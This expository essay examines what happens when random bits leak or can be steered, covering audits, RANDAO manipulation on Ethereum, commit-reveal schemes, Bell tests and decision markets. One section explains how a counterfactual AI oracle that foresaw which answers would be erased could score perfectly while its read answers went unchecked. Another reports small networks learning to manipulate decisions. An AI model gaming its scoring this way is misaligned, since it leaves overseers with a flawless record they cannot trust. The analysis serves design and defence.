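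Two of his other examples involve no contest. In one, a seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer will pay $450 for a 50 percent chance of getting the item, and each gains $50 on average. In the other, researchers want to know whether a job-training programme raises earnings. If they assign applicants at random, they don't need to model everything else that affects earnings, because none of it can be systematically related to the assignment.

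Steinhardt also argues that a program that works for every input is easier to reuse than one that needs its inputs to follow a particular distribution, and that randomising can provide that guarantee. From mathematics, he cites the question, long open in 2014, of whether random bits ever let an efficient algorithm do what no efficient deterministic one can. He thought the answer was probably no, but that a proof would come from building good pseudorandom numbers rather than from careful reasoning about inputs. OpenAI's proof that L = BPL has since supported Yudkowsky's position in the narrower case of algorithms with very little memory.

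The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Steinhardt argues persuasively that noise has uses without an adversary, but several of those uses fail if the wrong person can predict the noise. A seller who can predict the toss can agree to the trade only when he will keep the item, and pocket $450 each time. If the official who enrols applicants knows that the next place is in the training group, he can give it to the keenest applicant. The programme will then appear to raise earnings even if it does nothing, and the list of assignments will look perfectly random. Yudkowsky's test of giving someone else a copy of the string is therefore useful for any mechanism that relies on random bits, including those with no obvious opponent.

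### An oracle that people sometimes cannot read

The same check applies to a mechanism proposed for AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can still change the world. For example, an oracle rewarded for accuracy might forecast a bank failure because the forecast would start a run on the bank. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) presents Stuart Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle. A random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the operators score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the erased answer with what then happened. The oracle therefore scores best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer, and it can't raise its score by influencing readers.

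This reasoning assumes the oracle cannot tell which answers the random event will erase. Suppose the event erases ten answers in a thousand and the oracle can foresee which ten. If it predicts carefully on those, it gets a perfect score whatever it writes in the other 990, the only ones people read. The scoring gives it no reason either to deceive those readers or to be accurate, so its behaviour in those 990 answers depends on whatever else its training has produced. The operators see a flawless record, as the auditor does when the leak is perfect.

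*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the planning world, the model that the system uses to work out its answer. The oracle has no real random draw to predict, so the design's safety depends instead on whether the designers built the planning world correctly.

### Certificates made from noise

Tiny changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. Randomised smoothing guards against this by adding random noise to thousands of copies of the image, having the classifier label each one, and taking the most common label. A theorem then guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter the result. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) called this the strongest certification method at the time.

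The radius is usually calculated as σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, a label that comes up 90 percent of the time gives a radius of 0.32, and one that comes up 51 percent of the time gives 0.006. The user has to estimate p from the noisy copies, so if a faulty generator made a 51 percent label look like a 90 percent one, the certified radius would be about fifty times too large.

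Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that errors of this kind are possible. They altered a widely used generator so that its noise had slightly the wrong shape, then certified 500 images. In the most extreme version, one radius was 81 times too large, but the NIST tests easily detected that version in files of a million bits. The two versions hardest to detect overstated the radius by factors of up to 18 and 6. They more than doubled it for about one image in twenty, and for nearly three quarters of the images it was at most a tenth too large. The tests usually missed these two versions in files of up to 100,000 bits, but not in files of a million.

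These faults are biases, so enough data will reveal them, and Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the shape of the noise directly. A leak would be harder to find because the noise would still have the right shape. The estimate of p is sound only if the classifier behaves on the noisy copies as it typically does on others. A supplier who knew the noise in advance could, in principle, make the certificate wrong by building a classifier that does well on exactly those copies, much as the firm is honest in the reports it knows the auditor will open.

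*Position* (2025) looks beyond this attack and argues that a certificate of robustness does not yet make a model secure. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed how the main machine-learning frameworks produce random numbers and found no agreement on seeding. Some practices were plainly unsafe, such as taking the seed from a fixed string or the system clock. They also built RNGGuard, a tool that finds the random functions in a library's source code and replaces insecure ones when the program runs. In their trials with PyTorch, RNGGuard slowed programs moderately, and an alternative that tests the numbers while the program runs slowed them much more.

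These running tests are suited to detecting noise with the wrong distribution, as in the 2023 attack, but they would pass noise generated from a seed that somebody else knows. This matters most for differential privacy, which adds noise to the results of a computation so that nobody can work out any one person's data from them, but anyone who can reproduce the noise can subtract it.

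## What can a designer do instead of trusting the bits?

No test on the bits can rule out a leak, so a designer who worries about one can instead combine several sources of bits, let other people check each choice, look for signs of a leak outside the draw, or rewrite the rules so that a leak does less harm. Each remedy depends on different assumptions and fails in a different way.

### Adding several sources together

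Suppose two random beacons each broadcast a bit, and a user combines them with XOR, which gives 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. If one of the bits comes from a fair coin, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bit is, so an accomplice who knows the other bit in advance still can't predict the result. The same reasoning works for any number of beacons. Bennett and Smolin conclude that the XOR is unpredictable as long as at least one beacon is honest and none can react to the others.

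It is hard to keep the beacons from reacting to one another, because a dishonest operator who broadcasts a moment late can hear the other bits first. If they are 1, 0 and 1, their XOR is 0, so he sends a 1 if he wants the result to be 1. He can control every digit this way, whatever the honest beacons send. The strictest safeguard is to put the beacons so far apart, and synchronise them so closely, that light from one cannot reach another before the second one broadcasts. For beacons 300 kilometres apart, the clocks have to agree to within a thousandth of a second.

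For a user who cannot rule out a late beacon, Bennett and Smolin suggest time-sharing, which takes one bit from each beacon in turn. If k of the n beacons are dishonest, their accomplices know a fraction k/n of the bits and nothing about the rest, so the min-entropy is (n − k)/n per bit. With three beacons, one of them dishonest, a 300-bit string has a min-entropy of 200 bits. Picking one beacon at random and using it throughout would reduce the min-entropy of the whole string to about 1.6 bits, because the accomplices would have a one-in-three chance of knowing all of it. The Shannon entropy is about 200 bits in both cases, so it does not reflect the risk that the accomplices know the whole string.

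Whether it is enough for two thirds of a string to be unpredictable depends on how the string is used. If the digits steer a laser across a scene, a forger who knows a third of them in advance still can't fake the film. But if each digit decides a separate inspection, the accomplices can foresee a third of those decisions and know which ones they are.

Hashing all the beacons' digits together does not solve the problem either. An operator who broadcasts last can privately test different digits until the hash has the bits he wants. With about a million tries he can fix twenty bits, and Bennett and Smolin think he could fix several dozen. The rest stay unpredictable, but he can choose to fix the bits that matter most.

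### Sealed values and the last person to open one

Another way to stop people from reacting to each other is to make them commit to their choices first. Each participant chooses a long random number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and the group takes the XOR of all the numbers. Participants can't learn anything useful about a number from its hash, but they can use the hash to check whether someone has substituted a different number.

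Bob can still refuse to open his number. If he goes last, he knows what the result will be with his number and without it. If the result decides a coin toss and the others carry on without anyone who refuses, Bob gets the side he wants three times in four. If he and his allies all open last, and there are k of them including Bob, they can choose among 2ᵏ results. When the toss is computed by hashing the combined number, two colluders succeed 15 times in 16 and three succeed 255 times in 256. Starting again after a refusal is no better, because Bob can refuse again.

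The group can demand a deposit that Bob forfeits if he refuses. This works only if the deposit is worth more to him than another chance at the result, and an honest participant whose connection fails also loses the deposit.

Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of computers maintain together, generates its random numbers in a similar way. Every 12 seconds, one participant may add a block of transactions and collect the rewards. Thirty-two turns make up an epoch, and a random value called RANDAO determines who gets the turns in a later epoch, in proportion to each participant's deposit, or stake. Each block contains its author's digital signature on the epoch number, and the software XORs a hash of that signature into RANDAO. Only one signature is valid, so the author can't choose a convenient one, and nobody else can compute it in advance. The author can only publish the block or skip the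 turn. Someone who holds the last k turns of an epoch can therefore choose among 2ᵏ values, but they lose the rewards for any blocks they skip.

*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculated how much an attacker can gain from the best possible skipping strategy. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues) added a second trick, in which the attacker builds a block in secret, waits for an honest participant to publish the next one, and then releases a longer chain that leaves out the honest block and, with it, that participant's contribution to RANDAO. The table gives the share of turns an attacker would get.

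| Share of the stake | Skipping turns | Skipping turns and dropping others' blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

These gains are small for all but the largest participants, but they are averages over many turns. An attacker who wants one particular turn can do far better. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, found that a group with 28 percent of the stake, the share of the largest pool, could win any chosen turn with 65 percent probability. With 33 percent of the stake, the probability rises to 99.5 percent. The attacker starts several epochs early and uses each epoch's results to keep control of useful turns in later ones. A pool with 28 percent would skip only about 1.1 turns on average, which is hard to tell from ordinary network trouble.

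Nagy and colleagues searched two years of Ethereum's records, up to October 2024, and found no statistically significant traces of manipulation. The largest pool, Lido, had many opportunities, as it held the final turn of an epoch 47,694 times. It held exactly the last four turns in 737 epochs and missed any of the four in only three of these. The lack of manipulation is less surprising given that Lido consists of about thirty separate operators, according to *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*. That paper replayed an epoch in which Lido's operators held the last eight turns. A single owner of those turns could have compared all 256 possible values and obtained 16 turns in a later epoch instead of 7, or a net 12 after subtracting the four turns it would have had to skip.

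A designer could pass RANDAO's output through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a long time on any hardware but whose answer anyone can check quickly. The last participants would then have to publish or skip before they could know the result. This protection fails if somebody has much faster hardware than the designers expected. *Unpredictable RANDAO* instead proposes that a committee jointly produce each contribution, which would reduce the number of choices available to someone with the last k turns from 2ᵏ to k + 1.

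Commitments also help against the tax official who keeps drawing seeds until one selects an enemy for audit. He could commit to a secret seed before anyone files a return, then combine it with a public random number announced after the filing deadline. He couldn't steer the selection because he would have to choose his seed before the public number was known, and taxpayers couldn't predict it without his seed. He could still refuse to reveal the seed if he disliked the result, so the law would have to treat refusal as misconduct.

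### Choices that others can check

An auditor who learns the official's seed can check the official's past selections, but can also predict later ones. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2008) describes a generator that avoids this problem by letting anyone check its past output while only its owner can compute future output.

One of the insecure generators discussed earlier gets its next number by cubing the current one, which anybody can do. CSAR takes cube roots instead. Bob multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, n. Anyone can cube a number and find the remainder after division by n, but nobody knows a fast way to reverse this on a conventional computer without the primes.

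With the tiny value n = 33 and a public starting number of 2, Bob's sequence is

2, 29, 17, 8.

An auditor who receives the 29 can check that 29³ = 24,389 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Similarly, 17³ leaves 29 and 8³ leaves 17. To find the number after 8, the auditor would need the primes, although trial and error would also work with numbers this small. Bob's random choices are hashes of the numbers in the sequence, which hides the arithmetic that links them. The full protocol also hashes the sequence itself at regular intervals, a step Backes and colleagues need for their security proof.

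Bob must not choose the starting number alone, or he could try many until he found a sequence he liked. Instead, he and a group of witnesses generate it together by commit and reveal, which is safe if at least one witness is honest.

Backes and colleagues tested the protocol on a web server that stored customers' files and charged for storage by picking a file at random and billing its owner. Customers who could predict the picks would remove their files before being billed, and operators whose picks nobody could check might choose whom to bill. CSAR prevented both kinds of cheating and increased the data sent to the auditors by 4.2 percent. With a 1,024-bit n, a computer of the time took less than 20 microseconds to generate a number and less than 10 to check one. A modern version would need a longer n and somewhat more time.

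Bob can compute all his future choices on the first day. He can't change them without failing the check, but he can tell a friend. A tax official using CSAR could no longer single out his enemies for audits, but he could still warn someone of an audit years ahead. Backes and colleagues acknowledge this and consider tossing a new joint coin for every choice, which takes many more messages. They also consider making Bob's choices depend partly on the messages he receives, but two dishonest participants could then send each other messages that produce the choices they want.

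### Questions that a recording cannot answer

A Bell test, named after the physicist John Bell, sends random inputs to two separated devices and can show that their output bits did not exist before the devices produced them.

In each round, each device receives a question, 0 or 1, and gives an answer, 0 or 1. The pair wins if the answers match, except when both questions are 1, in which case the answers have to differ. Suppose the devices work from a recording. It must contain an answer for each question that a device might receive, say a₀ and a₁ for one device and b₀ and b₁ for the other. To win whatever the questions are, the recording would need

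a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the last condition. A recording can therefore win on at most three of the four pairs of questions, or 75 percent of the time if the questions are random. Devices that measure entangled quantum particles can win about 85 percent of the time.

A win rate clearly above 75 percent shows that nobody could have written down all the answers beforehand. It also limits how well an outsider can guess them. If the devices cannot signal to each other and win a fraction w of the rounds in the long run, an observer who knows the questions can guess both answers correctly with probability at most 5/2 − 2w. This limit is 100 percent at a win rate of 75 percent, and 90 percent at a win rate of 80 percent. Assuming quantum theory is correct gives a tighter limit.

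Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, ran the test on two ytterbium atoms in vacuum chambers about a metre apart. Over a month, the atoms won about 80.2 percent of 3,016 rounds. This guaranteed at least 42 new random bits with 99 percent confidence. The yield was low partly because the true win rate is very uncertain after a short run. The experiment also used about 6,000 random bits to choose the questions. A much longer run could produce more random bits than it used if experimenters asked the same pair of questions most of the time and the others only occasionally.

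The guarantee assumes that the devices obey quantum theory, that they do not communicate during a round, and that the questions are independent of the devices and reach them only when the round begins. A supplier who knew the questions in advance could prerecord answers that won every round. Pironio and colleagues did not actively block communication between the chambers, so they do not claim that their bits were private from an adversary who had built the equipment. A Bell test also cannot protect the bits once they are in a file that someone can copy.

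The certified string may not be uniform, and could even fail ordinary statistical tests until a further step compresses it.

In a game, Bob is more worried about Alice than about outsiders, and she may be holding the other device. Miller and Shi (2016), in *Certified randomness between mistrustful players*, proved that a win rate above the classical limit also prevents her from guessing his answer perfectly, even if she learns his question. But their bound is weak. At the win rate of the ytterbium experiment, it still allows her to be right up to 99.97 percent of the time.

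### A second audit

A designer can also accept that a source may leak and look for the consequences. In the audit scheme of the previous section, the 80 percent signal left 74 percent of all reports false, but only 20 percent of those the auditor opened. Suppose a colleague draws 50 reports using a separate source that does not leak. He should find about 37 false reports, while the auditor's results would lead him to expect ten. Someone betting on 74 percent against 20 percent would usually need to check only about ten of these reports to multiply their stake by a thousand.

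The difference shows that the reports she opened were not typical, but not how the firm knew which ones she would open. If both draws come from the same computer, or the same official sees both lists, the second audit will match the first even if the firm is cheating. A firm that falsifies fewer reports is also harder to catch. If it knows the first list perfectly and falsifies only 50 of the other reports, 50 separate audits find two or three violations on average, and none about 7 percent of the time.

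The 37 violations also depend on the firm not expecting the second audit. If the firm expects one with the same penalties, every report has at least a 5 percent chance of an audit that the firm can't foresee. This is just above the 4.8 percent needed for deterrence, so the firm files honestly and the second audit finds no violations.

The auditor can therefore get the same protection without any extra audits by drawing 50 of her original 100 from each of two sources. If one source leaks completely, the audits drawn from the other still deter the firm. Combining the two sources by XOR and drawing all 100 audits from the result would keep the full 10 percent chance, but only if neither source can react to the other. The split draw doesn't need that assumption, though it leaves the scheme very little margin of safety when one source leaks.

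### Forecasters who compete

Some mechanisms use random bits to do something that a different rule could do without them. One example is a decision market, in which an organisation asks forecasters what would happen if it took each of several actions, then chooses an action based on their answers.

The organisation can check the forecast only for the action it takes, so a forecaster can sometimes raise his score by lying about the other actions. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example with two actions, the first with a 50 percent chance of success and the second with a 25 percent chance. The forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. If he is honest, the organisation takes the first action, and his expected score is −1. If he says that the first action has only a 20 percent chance, the organisation takes the second,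 which is less likely to succeed but has a more predictable outcome, and his expected score rises to −0.81.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if an organisation always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop a lone forecaster from misreporting to influence the decision. Chen and colleagues showed a year later that the organisation can prevent this by choosing at random. It gives every action some chance of being taken, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability it gave the chosen action. Each forecast then contributes the same amount to his expected score however likely the action is, so he gains nothing by making an action more or less likely.

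The organisation can use this method only if it knows the exact chances, is willing to take a terrible action now and then, and has a draw that the forecaster can't foresee. If he knows that today's draw will favour whatever looks best, he can again gain by lying about the first action.

Hudson removes the random draw by having two forecasters compete. Each receives his own score minus the other's. The organisation uses the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster is honest and the other says the first action has a 20 percent chance. The organisation believes the honest one and takes the first action, and the liar's expected score is 0.32 below his rival's. If both tell the same lie, the organisation takes the second action and both receive zero, but either could gain 0.32 by switching to the truth. A forecaster who exaggerates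 the second action's chance also loses, because the organisation takes that action and the result exposes his error. Steering the organisation to a more predictable action no longer helps either forecaster, since it raises both scores equally.

The proof assumes that the forecasters share the same information. If one knows more than the other about a particular action, he can profit by steering the organisation towards it. The result also doesn't cover forecasters who have a stake in the decision or who can pay each other. When both are honest, they score zero on average, so the organisation would need another way to pay for their work. Hudson also trained small neural networks as forecasters in an artificial environment with eight actions. Ordinary training taught them to manipulate the choice, while competitive training avoided this, even when the two forecasts differed slightly. Competitive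 training also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.

### How quickly does the outcome get worse?

Any of these remedies can fail, so a designer should calculate what happens when one does. The designer can assume that a participant has some advantage in predicting or choosing the bits, work out that participant's best response, and repeat the calculation for larger advantages. In matching pennies, the loss grows in proportion to the advantage, so a small advantage does little damage. But the audit scheme loses nothing until the advantage exceeds the scheme's margin of safety, and then most of the reports become false at once.

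The jump occurs because every falsified report earns the firm the same amount, so all the unflagged reports become worth falsifying at the same moment. If the gains instead ranged evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty stayed at 20, the firm would falsify the reports with the largest gains first.

| Reports the signal sorts correctly | False reports if each earns 1 | False reports if gains range from 0 to 1 |
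|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 660 | 31 |
| 80% | 740 | 329 |
| 90% | 820 | 617 |
| 100% | 900 | 900 |

Both versions fail completely if the leak is perfect, but the second fails gradually as the leak becomes more accurate. An authority that can cap the gain from most kinds of report would do well to vary the caps, or at least to set them so low that only a very accurate signal makes cheating worthwhile. More audits or larger penalties also help, because the signal must then sort more of the reports correctly before cheating is worthwhile. The required share is 83 percent with 200 audits instead of 100, and about 96 percent with a penalty of 200 instead of 20.

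A simple bound covers many other cases. Someone who can choose among N draws can raise the probability of any event from p to at most Np. Likewise, someone who learns k bits about a draw can multiply their chance of guessing it by at most 2ᵏ. Ten bits about a Megabucks draw, for example, improve a single ticket's chance from 1 in 14 million to at most about 1 in 14,000. So a designer who can limit the choices or the leaked bits can make the harmful event so unlikely that even the multiplied probability is acceptable. A tax official who can choose among 16 draws, each selecting 5 percent of taxpayers, can get one particular enemy audited 56 percent of the time, but has almost no chance of getting ten enemies audited in the same year.

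*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates how the gain from manipulating RANDAO depends on what the turns are worth. If every turn pays the same, someone with 35 percent of the stake can earn about 6 percent more by skipping turns strategically than by playing honestly. If five or more turns in a row also bring a large bonus, the gain is 14 to 15 percent. Such a bonus might come from controlling the chain long enough to distort a price that other contracts rely on. The bonus gives the attacker more to gain from manipulating the random numbers, but doesn't make them easier to manipulate.

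The bonus is hypothetical, and Alpturer and colleagues note that profits of this kind are still rare on Ethereum. They also tried two changes to the rules. The first, longer epochs, reduced the gain under every payment scheme they considered, because an attacker's final turns then influence a smaller share of the total. The second is a fine for skipping any of the last eight turns in an epoch. The fine is highest for the final turn and increases with the number skipped. For each payment scheme, they looked for the smallest fine that makes honest play essentially the best strategy. Participants whose computers fail near the end of an epoch would have to pay it too.
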